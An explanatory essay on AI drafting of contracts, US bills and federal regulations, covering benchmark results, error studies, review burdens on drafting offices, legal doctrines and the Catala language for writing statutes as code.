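Harvey, a company that sells AI tools for legal work, uses a strict standard of this kind. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) score long legal tasks on an "all-pass" basis, so partial success earns nothing. LLM Stats' *Legal Agent Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5 at 13.3% in June 2026. The tasks are harder and more varied than those in the LegalBenchmarks study, and a failed attempt may still save a lawyer hours. But the strict standard is the relevant one for operative text, because one wrong clause can cost more than all the others are worth. According to Blockchain News, agents that checked and revised their own drafts passed 1.5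 percentage points more often on average, which is a useful gain, but most tasks were still incomplete.

The Crosby-micro1 RedlineBench tests negotiation by having models exchange several rounds of changes to a software services contract. GPT-5.5 scored highest, according to micro1, one of the two companies behind the benchmark. Companies that sell related products or services do much of the testing in this field, and *There's No Free Benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks can be captured, watered down and abused.

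*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) helps a reviewer see where to look, which an average score does not. It tests four small models on 22 types of clause and defines 34 ways a clause can fail, such as leaving out an essential exception or assuming the wrong jurisdiction's law. A reviewer could turn the list into specific questions, as the wedding guest in Zwolle might have done with Article 1:67.

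### What the law professors preferred

For a Stanford study from May 2026, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026) asked 16 American law professors to write and answer 40 questions of the kind that students ask about contract law. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written each one. They preferred the AI answer to the professor's in 75.33% of 2,918 comparisons, and the models did about as well as the best professor. The professors flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues'.

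According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the models did not win simply by writing more. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also come first in the LegalBenchmarks test (ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*), but it was no longer new by May 2026.

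These results are good evidence that models can explain contract law and apply it to the facts in a question, skills a drafter also needs. They are much weaker evidence about drafting. Sarath Sanga, a Yale professor and co-author, pointed out that in law two opposing arguments can both be good. But if the parties to a contract agreed to a 10% penalty, a draft that says 9% is wrong. A student's question also includes all the relevant facts, while a drafter may have to collect them from emails and screenshots. And a short answer doesn't have to stay consistent with a definition 15 pages earlier, as a contract clause might.

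The consequences of an error also differ, because a student who gets a misleading answer can ask again or read the case, whereas a party who signs a misleading clause is bound by it. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, did not recommend adopting AI tutors wholesale, but he thought the results counted against blanket scepticism.

### Errors in contracts that companies signed

LegalBenchmarks measured first drafts. Signed contracts have usually been through negotiation and at least some review, so they should contain fewer errors. Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* (2026) covers 3,019 contracts that more than 500 public companies signed and filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2005 and 2026. Spellbook sells AI software for drafting and reviewing contracts and used its own product to find the errors.

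The software flagged at least one issue in about 60% of the contracts and 3,661 issues in all, or roughly one for every 16 pages. Many were minor. It gave 94 its highest severity grade, meaning that the mistake makes the contract substantially worse for at least one party. There were about three of these serious issues per hundred contracts overall, but 15 per hundred in agreements to buy notes and 12 per hundred in purchases of shares or assets.

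Some of the examples are plainly errors. A technology company's bonds started to earn interest on the day they matured, thirty years after issue. A purchase agreement sent every dispute to the Texas courts and then, in the next provision, to binding arbitration. A mining company's loan agreement gave its borrowing limit as $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures. According to Spellbook, the loan agreement leaves a court without a clear answer, but courts often prefer the words in such a conflict and might enforce a limit that neither the lender nor the borrower had agreed to.

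The 60% figure depends heavily on what counts as an issue. Spellbook says it counted only objective mistakes evident from the document itself, but its definition also covers ambiguities and clauses that "may not work as written", on which careful lawyers could disagree. Spellbook gives no false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how many of the 3,661 flags were wrong. The conclusion that lawyers miss errors AI can catch is also the company's main sales argument.

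Spellbook calls its numbers a minimum, partly because the software had only the filed documents. This does hide some errors, such as a forgotten clause, which leaves nothing to flag. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a study of how well models spot contract flaws, describes a casino construction contract that omitted a waiver of certain damages. The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee under the contract. But false alarms inflate Spellbook's count, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

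The title describes the errors as human, though AI may have helped draft some of the most recent contracts. The older contracts are a safer baseline because they predate today's language models. Spellbook found 1.15 issues per contract for 2005–2009 and 0.98 for 2015–2019. Even allowing for many false alarms, errors in signed contracts were common then, including in contracts that large companies had paid lawyers to negotiate.

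The 60% can't be compared with the LegalBenchmarks scores. The Spellbook contracts average about 20 pages, while the LegalBenchmarks tasks took a lawyer 13 minutes. One broken cross-reference is enough for a contract to count towards the 60%, whereas a clause fails the LegalBenchmarks test if it ignores the client's instructions, even if its cross-references are perfect. A fair comparison would need AI-drafted contracts that had gone through the same negotiation and review as the human ones.

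### Whether a model can record a deal

Mik (2026) argues in *Contractual Deepfakes* that a model can imitate a contract but cannot draft one for a particular transaction. A contract is an agreement, and the document only records it. The right clause depends on what the parties want and what they are trading, so likely wording is not enough. For example, delivery terms for 100 tonnes of coconuts do not suit an underwater cable, however often those terms appear in other contracts.

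Common wording can also be legally out of date. In *Makdessi*, English courts replaced the test for penalty clauses set by *Dunlop*, a 1915 decision. Lawyers wrote clauses with *Dunlop* in mind for over a century and have had the new test for little more than a decade. Mik expects a model to reproduce the older wording because there is more of it.

Her main distinction is between an enforceable contract and a "viable" one, which suits the transaction and complies with the applicable law. She accepts that generated text can be enforceable and bind the people who sign it, so she worries that the parties may be held to a contract neither wanted. Courts can strike out a bad clause, imply a missing term or rectify a slip, but she doubts that they would make dozens of such repairs, since at some point the judge would be writing the contract for the parties.

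In *Generative Contracts*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, Spencer Williams reaches a more favourable view after testing GPT-4. Williams, a professor at California Western School of Law, used it to write 13 types of contract, including a residential lease, a nondisclosure agreement and a bill of sale. The prompts were simple. For the employment contract, he gave only the names, the state, the job title and a salary of $100,000.

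Williams found the contracts enforceable, because each contained the elements needed for a binding agreement, and functional, because each captured the essence of the deal in the prompt. He also found them worse than lawyers' contracts. The commercial lease did not mention subleasing. The nondisclosure agreement inconsistently capitalised its main defined term, "Confidential Information", which could lead to a dispute over whether the capitalised and uncapitalised forms mean the same thing. These are his own assessments, as no court has considered the documents.

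Mik and Williams reach different conclusions, but both think a court would enforce a simple generated contract, and neither would use a model to write a complex business deal from scratch. They disagree about what the user would otherwise have done. Williams has in mind people who cannot afford a lawyer, and cites a finding that low-income Americans get no help, or too little, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. For them, a flawed written contract may be better than an oral one. Mik compares the generated contract with a good template. She argues that someone has to read all of a generated contract, whereas a reviewer who knows the template can concentrate on the changes.

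Mik has the stronger argument on Williams's main example, in which Alice sells a used car to Bob. As Williams notes, the California motor vehicle department already publishes a bill of sale. Williams replies that a form offers only the terms its author thought of, while a model can add a warranty on request. That flexibility is valuable, but the added terms are also the ones Alice and Bob are least able to check. Because Alice and Bob are hypothetical, the case study can't show how often real buyers would notice that a warranty covers the wrong thing.

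Mik's account of contracts has held up better than her account of what models cannot do. She writes that models cannot reliably apply the law to new situations, but the Stanford professors preferred AI answers on questions that often required this. She also argues that a model cannot go back and correct text it has generated. This is true of a single pass, but the agents in Harvey's test revised their drafts. A lawyer can also use a model and a template together, by asking the model to edit a trusted template and then comparing the two versions.

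Her point about the missing transaction does not depend on how capable the model is. If two people settle a term on the phone and nobody includes it in the prompt, the model's draft can match it only by chance. Mik thinks that describing the whole background might take more words than the contract. That may be true of a complicated venture, but the deal behind the Scion agreement was in an email that anyone could have pasted into a prompt. A draft based on a template still needs to be compared with such a record, as the copied error in the later Scion agreements shows.

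### Reading an ambiguous clause against its drafter

When a clause has two reasonable meanings and other evidence doesn't settle which is right, courts sometimes choose the one less favourable to the party who supplied the wording. This rule, called *contra proferentem* (Latin for "against the one who puts it forward"), gives drafters a reason to be clear and protects people who had no say in the wording.

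No known ruling applies the rule to text from a language model, but existing principles suggest how a court would start. The model is not a party to the contract and has no rights to lose. Under the American Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the case law, courts prefer the meaning that works against the party who supplies the words or from whom the writing comes. A landlord who generates a lease and hands it to a tenant fits that description as well as one who copies a lease from a book. A landlord who argued that they never chose the ambiguous phrase would probably fail, because they chose to offer it and could have rewritten it first.

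If the parties write the prompts together, neither has proposed the wording to the other, so the rule that ambiguous wording is read against the party who proposed it may not help. The court would then have to rely on the rest of the contract and the circumstances. If each side's model has rewritten the same clause several times, the draft history and the prompts could show who introduced the ambiguity. Many commercial contracts avoid that inquiry by stating that no party counts as the drafter. English courts give the rule little weight in contracts negotiated between businesses of similar bargaining power.

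Consumers in the United Kingdom have stronger protection. Under section 69 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, if a term in a consumer contract could have different meanings, the meaning most favourable to the consumer prevails. This rule does not depend on who drafted the term, so a business could not avoid it by arguing that its software wrote the term.

AI drafting could also affect how judges interpret small differences in wording. Judges often assume that parties chose their words deliberately, so a change from "shall" to "may" between two clauses looks significant. Mik notes that courts can consider the quality of the drafting when they weigh the wording against commercial sense. A judge who knows that nobody chose each word might therefore read less into small variations. This would not help a party whose clause is clear but wrong. The chalet owners in *Arnold v Britton*, for example,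 could not have avoided a yearly increase by showing that a model had suggested it.

No court is known to have ruled on whether a contract drafted by a language model is valid, or on what such a contract means. Disputes take years to reach judgment, many commercial ones go to private arbitration, and a judge seldom has reason to record what software a drafter used. Courts may already have enforced AI-drafted contracts without knowing it. Mik finds nothing in existing case law to suggest that different rules apply to generated text.

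## AI-drafted bills and regulations in the United States

A faulty contract usually affects only the parties, but a faulty statute or regulation affects everyone it covers, and judges can seldom correct it. In the United States, specialist drafters and formal procedures check much of this text before it takes effect. AI now lets other people produce drafts far faster than those specialists can read them.

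### The House's drafting office

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel is a team of nonpartisan lawyers who turn the proposals of members of the House of Representatives into bills. Warren Burke, who heads it, told a House budget panel in 2025 that his office had prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024 (*Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). The office prepared nearly three bills for every one that members introduced.

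The office has hired more lawyers, but Ballou (2024), Burke's predecessor, described a two-year apprenticeship in which each new lawyer typically has two trainers. These trainers are experienced drafters, who have less time for bills while they train others. By Burke's figures, the office had 47 lawyers averaging 15.5 years' experience in 2018, and 73 averaging 12.1 years in April 2025. Their combined experience grew by about 21%, from roughly 730 to 880 years, while the number of bills introduced in each Congress grew by 43% over about the same period.

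In 2026 Politico reported that AI was making the office's job harder, drawing on eight current and former officials with experience of the office. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises the findings. Four congressional staffers said that drafting with AI was becoming routine in the House. A person who has advised the office on AI said anonymously that the office spends more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than it would need to write the same text from scratch, but the report includes no timings to support this. Burke was more cautious in testimony in March 2026. He said he was "bracing" for AI to add to the workload, and that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it.

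The number of requests is weak evidence of a flood. Requests rose by 72% in the first 60 days of the current Congress compared with the same period two years earlier, but by only 5.7% over the first 13 months, from 21,979 to 23,239. The counts also do not measure how long each request took, which was the adviser's complaint.

An AI draft saves time overall only if

g + c + f < w

Here g is the time needed to generate the draft, c the time to check it, f the time to fix it, and w the time an expert would need to write it from scratch. A congressional aide who uses a chatbot sees only g, which may be a few minutes, because the drafting office does the checking and fixing. The aide can therefore save an afternoon, perhaps without ever learning that the House as a whole lost a day.

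The office recently introduced a "formatting only" track, in which it formats a client's text without any legal review. Burke explained that not every client wants a full review, and that the track frees lawyers for those who do. But an AI-drafted bill that takes this track can look professional even though no lawyer in the office has checked what it does. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, describes a similar risk in McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* Lobbyists could use AI to write an amendment and hand it directly to a committee chair, and it could pass without a lawyer reading it. Priestley knew of no case where this had happened.

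### How one wrong term changes who is paid

Wade Ballou, who ran the drafting office until 2024, told Politico that AI has trouble deciding whether money should be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant". The four can appear in nearly identical sentences but benefit different people.

Suppose a bill is meant to give $2,000 to every family that buys a heat pump. A credit reduces the tax the family owes by $2,000. If the credit is refundable, the government pays the family whatever is left of the credit after the tax reaches zero. A deduction reduces the family's taxable income, so its value depends on the family's tax rate. An exclusion lets the family leave a payment out of its taxable income, such as $2,000 from an employer towards the heat pump. It does not help a family that receives no such payment. A grant is money from a government agency, which the agency can pay only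 if Congress has provided the funds.

| Wording of the bill | Family that owes no income tax | Family taxed at 12% | Family taxed at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable credit of $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Non-refundable credit of $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Deduction of $2,000 | $0 | $240 | $700 |
| Exclusion of a $2,000 employer payment | $0 | $240 | $700 |
| Tax-free grant of $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

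The table assumes that the two taxed families owe at least $2,000 and that anyone can claim the deduction. If the draft has "deduction" where the sponsor wanted a refundable credit, the poorest family gets nothing and the richest gets the most. A proofreader would find nothing wrong with the clause. A court would be unlikely to correct it under the scrivener's-error doctrine, because Congress could sensibly enact a deduction for heat pumps.

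A checker can expose the error by calculating what a few sample families would receive. A computer can do this if someone has written the statute as code. A cost estimate might also reveal the error. With a million families in each of the three groups, the refundable credit would cost $6 billion and the deduction $940 million. A sponsor who expected the larger figure would probably ask why the estimate was so much lower, but many bills never receive a formal estimate.

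Ballou's example also explains why repairing a draft can take longer than writing one. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes the method of Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members first settled the policy in outline. Hussey then questioned their staff about the choices it left open and the alternatives before writing the text. A chatbot asked for a bill produces text with those choices already made, so the drafting lawyer has to work out which of them the member intended. But Congress had moved away from Hussey's method long before AI. From the mid-1990s, the House's tax committee required legislative text before it would debate a proposal.

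Definitions cause similar trouble. A person who works with the office told Politico that a bill defining "State" as the 50 states can exclude Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a federal programme. The definition looks complete to a reader who is not thinking about Washington, so a checker needs a list of everyone the programme should cover.

Wrong references to existing law are easier for software to catch. Many bills amend the law by striking certain words from a numbered section and inserting others. The House has software, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change existing statutes. The Next Web reports that the software returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence, so it should return one for a bill that amends a nonexistent section. It may not do so if the bill amends the wrong section and that section exists, but a drafter who reads the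 comparison has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

Politico found no bill voted on in either house of Congress that was entirely AI-written. This doesn't show how many contain some AI text, and one staffer said that people who use AI tend not to talk about it. In January 2026, a group of House conservatives presented a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that they had prepared with their own AI tool, the "Byrd Bot". According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), they built it to generate text that complies with the Byrd Rule, which requires every provision in certain budget bills to affect the budget. The drafting office has been more restricted. By March, a group of its staff was testing Microsoft Copilot, mainly for tasks such as legal research.

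### The test of AI bill summaries

The Congressional Research Service, which writes the official summaries of bills, has run the largest known test of AI on congressional text. Over two years it tried six language models on about 1,000 bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee on 25 June 2026 that less than 3% of the resulting summaries met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). Legis1, a political news service, puts the number of summaries at 3,000, so fewer than 90 passed.

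An error in a bill's summary doesn't change the bill's legal effect. But busy legislators may rely on the summary when deciding how to vote, so a bad summary makes their vote a weaker check on the bill.

The 3% figure is hard to interpret. Accounts of the hearing do not name the six models tested. The tools they name, ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, are those the service plans to compare in a 12-month evaluation in fiscal year 2027. Some of the models tested may have been two years old by the time of the hearing, and the overall rate does not show whether the later ones did better. The six models cannot all have summarised all 1,000 bills, because that would have produced 6,000 summaries. The service also gave no breakdown by standard, so the figure does not separate summaries that misstate a bill, which are dangerous, from accurate ones that include an irrelevant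 detail and need only a quick edit. There is also no figure for how many first drafts by the service's own analysts would have passed.

The result is still good evidence that the service could not have published these summaries unedited. Donfried's staff have since divided the work into steps and are looking for those that AI can do well, such as identifying which bills are about to reach the House floor so that analysts can summarise them first. In the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried says training a model on legislative data would depend on funding for a new platform. In March, the Library of Congress, the service's parent body, had requested $5.4 million for one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

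Some members of Congress already use AI in their legislative work. In June, an amendment summary from Representative Anna Paulina Luna reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Luna said that she had not used AI to write the amendment itself and that "most staff use it".

### The Transportation Department's plan for Gemini

Federal agencies write regulations under powers that Congress gives them, and a valid regulation binds people much as a statute does. In January 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google Gemini, a family of language models, to write regulations. The department's rules cover matters such as aircraft safety, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

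The department had demonstrated the plan to more than 100 employees in December 2025. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something that looked like a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the document in which an agency publishes a planned rule for comment. One employee recalled that the draft appeared to contain only the supporting explanation, without the rule text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

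The presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Three people who attended said he showed little concern about hallucinations, because he expected staff to catch them. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". At a later meeting, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said the rules only had to be "good enough".

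If drafting takes 20 minutes, almost all of the 30 days remain for checking, which could be enough for a short technical amendment. It may not be enough for a complicated safety rule, which has to be checked against engineering evidence, earlier rules and court decisions. The department also has fewer people to do the checking, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

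Other agencies have similar projects. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the repeal documents. Repeals need as much checking as new rules because they also change people's rights.

Nobody appears to have identified a published federal rule that AI drafted. ProPublica's closest example was a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that a department employee said AI had helped to write, but it was still unpublished in January. The FAA has since published several proposals, including new medical standards for pilots with some forms of diabetes. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists their titles, dates and comment deadlines but doesn't include how they were drafted, so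 an AI-drafted rule could already be in force.

### What the later checks can catch

A federal rule normally goes through three outside checks that a contract does not. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, reviews significant rules before publication. The agency then publishes the proposal, invites comments and must respond to the important ones in its final rule. After that, anyone the rule harms can ask a court to set it aside.

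| Check | What the reviewer has besides the draft | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House review | The government's policies, other agencies' views, the estimate of costs and benefits | Missing regulatory text, clashes with other agencies, costs that do not fit the rule | Technical mistakes outside the reviewers' expertise |
| Public comment | Commenters' own records, equipment and research | Unworkable requirements, wrong figures, misdescribed studies | Mistakes that benefit the people who read the proposal |
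| Court review | The statute and the agency's record | Rules beyond the agency's powers, reasons that contradict the evidence, ignored comments | Mistakes over which nobody sues, and unwise choices with adequate reasons |

In a hypothetical rule on pipeline valves, the agency's engineers decided on an inspection every 12 months, but the AI draft requires one only every 24. White House economists might notice if the cost estimate still assumes yearly inspections. Pipeline companies would know that 24 months was unusual, but the mistake saves them money, so they have little reason to mention it. A safety group might object, and if the agency ignores the objection, a court can set the rule aside because the evidence supports 12 months and the agency never explained 24.

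The error is more likely to go uncorrected if the same model also writes the explanation and the cost estimate. All three documents may then contain the 24-month figure, just as General Motors' checklist, form and escrow agreement all contained the same wrong file number. To catch the error, someone has to check them against the engineers' decision, which is the only document with the right number.

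Public comment is the most valuable of the three checks for technical errors, because commenters do not depend on the agency's papers. But it works only if someone at the agency notices the comments that point out errors. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Transportation Department uses AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment. These labels are a poor guide to which comments identify errors, because a company that supports the valve rule but points out that the interval is wrong would be labeled a supporter.

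Ascher's *First Principles* essay suggests that agencies measure this risk by running the AI on comments from past rulemakings, where staff have already identified the significant ones, and comparing the results. Before relying on the tool, an agency would learn what share of the significant comments the AI caught. AI-written comments could also weaken the public comment process. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries that a mass of them could bury comments from people the rule affects.

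Courts judge a rule mainly by the reasons the agency gave for it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs most rulemaking, they must set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) lists the usual grounds: the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooked an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is wholly implausible.

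This makes supporting text more important in a regulation than in a brief. A court may strike down a rule that an agency justified with an invented study, whereas a litigant can cite an invented case and still win, as the parties in *Leiske* did. The presenter at the Transportation Department's demonstration reportedly called most of what goes into these explanations "word salad", but the department would have to defend them in court.

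It is less clear whether a court could strike down a rule just because AI wrote it. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, points out that people generally cannot tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions. That would matter a great deal if the agency had let a model choose the inspection interval, but much less if engineers chose it and a model wrote the paragraph explaining their reasons, since a judge can assess the paragraph on its merits. Ascher argues that an agency breaks the law if its staff approve a model's output without properly reviewing it, but accepts that no court has tested the argument.

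A challenger would also need evidence of what happened inside the agency. The Center for Progressive Reform examined SweetREX, an AI tool that the US housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used in decisions about regulations. The Center warns that private contractors develop many government AI systems, and that agencies often skip a thorough transparency audit when they buy these systems quickly on commercial terms. An agency may then be unable to explain its own tool.

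### The arguments for and against AI drafting

Supporters' best argument is that many lawmakers have almost no help. Priestley says legislators in Vermont and many other states have no office and no paid staff. She uses AI to research and develop bills, then asks another person to review them. After AI led her to a California privacy law, she asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had been involved in such efforts, and then introduced a bill based on that law.

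Human drafting is also less impressive than it sounds. "A lot of legislation is written by 20 year old interns," Calo told McQue, though more senior staff then review it. Lobbyists and interest groups also write bills that legislators adopt with few changes. People put the wrong number of months in the Deficit Reduction Act and mistakenly made the deletion that led to *Lamie*. It is therefore often fairer to compare an AI draft with an intern's or a lobbyist's than with one by a lawyer who has spent fifteen years in the drafting office.

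Critics reply that interns write slowly, which limits how much bad text the experts have to read. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the House drafting office, expects AI to multiply the volume a hundredfold. He offered no calculation, and the 5.7% rise in requests is far smaller. But his underlying worry is sound, because the office can't train new drafters as fast as aides can generate bills. Ascher's *First Principles* essay proposes that agencies use AI to produce only as much text as staff can properly review, and avoid it where checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can easily check a model's conclusion that a rule fits one named case, but would struggle to check that it fits every relevant case.

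Another objection is that drafting is how people discover what they have not decided. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, says that "[i]f you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking". With the heat pump bill, an aide who had to choose between a credit and a deduction would at least have asked what the difference was. TaxProf Blog suggests using AI to restore some of that process, by consulting it repeatedly while the policy takes shape instead of asking once for a finished bill. If the AI's output included the question of whether families who owe no tax should benefit, that would cover part of Hussey's job, and the aide could handle the question much more easily than a 40-page draft.

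Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed an experiment that would help settle the dispute. Researchers would have trained people and language models look for errors in the same draft legislation, then compare what each found. The drafting office could also test the anonymous adviser's claim by recording how long its lawyers spend on AI drafts, other outside drafts and bills they write themselves.

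### California's proposed limit

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, wants to amend the state constitution to limit AI. She planned to introduce the amendment on 7 December 2026, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026). It needs two-thirds majorities in both houses of the legislature and then voters' approval. That vote will probably not happen before 2028 unless the state calls a special election.

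The amendment would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in making laws, and any law made that way would be invalid. Krell does not propose a complete ban on AI in drafting, and she says legislators could still use it for research and analysis, including summarising and comparing laws. She did not explain who would determine whether AI had replaced human decision-making, or how.

In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative in Arizona, used ChatGPT to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes, and the bill became law. Kolodin chose the subject, read the result and put his name to it, and the legislature voted for the whole bill. But the wording of a statute determines whom it covers. If a legislator accepts a model's wording because it sounds right, the model's output has in effect determined whom the law covers, even though people took every formal step.

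Kolodin disclosed his use of ChatGPT. Without such an admission, a challenger would need prompts, drafts and emails from a legislator's office, and would have to show how much thought people gave to the model's output. The style of the text would be weak evidence, and because statutes rarely cite cases, they would seldom contain invented authorities like those that exposed the Quebec arbitrator. Once a bill is signed, federal judges will not even check that both houses passed the same words, whereas the amendment could require California's judges to examine what legislators were thinking.

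Invalidating the law would also be a severe remedy, because people may have relied on it for years before a court found that a model had made a decisive choice. The remedy would give opponents of any statute a reason to look for chatbot logs. Calo warns that a restriction of this kind has to be precise about what it forbids and to whom. On Krell's description, a legislator who spent a week revising a model's draft could face a challenge, but one who copied a lobbyist's bill without reading it would be safe if the lobbyist had written it without AI.

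## Writing a statute as a program: the Catala language

A computer can test a bill like the heat pump one on every kind of family the bill distinguishes, but only once someone has written the bill as a program. Catala is a programming language for doing this, developed by researchers in France and at Microsoft with lawyers, mainly for tax and benefit law. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes the language's design.

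Formalisation is the translation of ordinary language into logic or code. It makes formal verification possible, which means proving mathematically that a text or program, once expressed in logic, has a stated property. Governments routinely formalise statutes to calculate taxes and benefits by computer, but they do so without formal verification. Some of these programs have worked badly. The French military's pay rules include 174 bonuses and supplements, and three attempts to modernise the pay software failed. Some military families received a payment of three cents or learned years later that they owed the state huge sums.

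### Statute and code in one document

Merigoux and colleagues interviewed lawyers and programmers at a large French administration about how they turned statutes into software. The lawyers wrote a detailed description of the calculation, and the programmers wrote code from it, often without looking at the statute. When the description was ambiguous, the programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers.

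In Catala, the statute and the program are one document. A programmer and a lawyer work on it together. The programmer copies in an article of the law and writes the code for it directly underneath, and the lawyer checks the code against the article. When the legislature amends an article, the programmer knows which lines to change.

A compiler then translates the Catala program into an ordinary programming language that a government's existing systems can run. Merigoux and colleagues proved the most delicate step of this translation correct with F*, a program that checks mathematical proofs. That step is roughly 100 lines of the compiler, and its proof took one person a month and about 3,500 lines. The proof doesn't cover every feature of the language. The compiler also runs a separate version of those 100 lines, and the researchers compared it with the proved version by reading the two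 side by side.

The proof also starts from the Catala code, so it cannot show that the code matches the statute. If a coder types 36 months where the statute has 13, the proof still holds and the compiled program applies 36 months.

### A general rule and its exceptions

Statutes usually give a general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes much later. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts the profit from selling a main home if the seller owned and lived in it for two of the previous five years. The next paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000, another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and a third denies the exemption to anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years.

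Catala is based on default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception overrides it. Unlike in ordinary logic, a new fact can undo a valid conclusion. For example, learning about an earlier sale can change a profit from tax-free to taxable.

Suppose a statute on family allowances has three articles. This example adapts one about income tax from *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024), and the code is slightly simplified.

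| Article | Catala code |
|---|---|
| 1. A household receives $100 a month. | `definition allowance equals $100` |
| 2. A household with a yearly income of $10,000 or less receives $200 a month. | `exception definition allowance under condition income <= $10,000 consequence equals $200` |
| 3. A household with three or more children receives $150 a month. | `exception definition allowance under condition children >= 3 consequence equals $150` |

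For each household, the program counts the exceptions that apply. If none apply, it uses the general rule. If one applies, it uses that exception. If two or more apply, it stops and reports a conflict.

A household with one child and an income of $30,000 therefore gets $100. With an income of $8,000 it gets $200, and with four children and $30,000 it gets $150. But a household with four children and $8,000 meets the conditions of both Article 2 and Article 3, so the program stops. It is unclear from the three articles whether the drafter meant such a household to get $200, $150, or $250, which is the basic amount plus both increases.

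An ordinary program would probably hide the problem. A programmer would write a test for income and then one for children, and the computer would apply the rule for the first test that succeeded. Large poor families would get $200 because the income test came first, even though nobody had decided that they should.

The drafter then has to resolve the conflict, and can make Article 3 an exception to Article 2, make Article 2 an exception to Article 3, or add a fourth article for households that qualify under both. Catala can express all three. The program reports a conflict even if both exceptions give the same amount. This is sensible because a later amendment to one of them could make the amounts differ.

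The program also raises an error when the statute does not cover a case. If Article 1 covered only households with children, no article would apply to a childless household with an income of $30,000, and the program would stop without returning a result.

Neither error proves that the statute is defective. The coder may have missed a sentence elsewhere that gives one exception priority, so a lawyer still has to check the statute's text.

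### Searching for conflicts automatically

The example's conflict appears only when the program runs on a large, poor household. CUTECat, a tool that Goutagny and colleagues built for Catala, searches for such cases. It runs the program on one household and records the conditions that determined the result, such as an income above $10,000 and fewer than three children. It then reverses one condition, uses an automatic solver to find a household that fits the new combination, and runs the program again. Testing every combination takes only four households for the three articles, but would take 1,024 for ten independent exceptions.

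The largest Catala program at the time, for French housing benefits, was 19,655 lines long, including the text of the law. CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases for it in under seven hours of computing time. Where possible, it used round sums of money so that a lawyer could redo the calculation by hand.

To test the tool, the researchers planted 20 errors in the housing program by deleting or duplicating exceptions or reversing conditions. It found all 20, averaging about half a second each. But they had confirmed that every planted error produced either a conflict or a case with no answer. An error that only makes the amount wrong produces neither, so a lawyer would have to find it by calculating some of the test cases independently, and there are too many (186,390) to check them all. The researchers planted errors because they knew of no collection of Catala programs with real conflicts,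 so the experiment also can't show how often real statutes contain conflicts.

### What the coders found, and how long it took

Merigoux and colleagues formalised about 15% of Section 121, including its most-used exceptions, in four two-hour sessions. At that pace the whole section would take about 53 hours, though they expected the rest to be easier. They thought a small team could formalise the entire US tax code in a few years.

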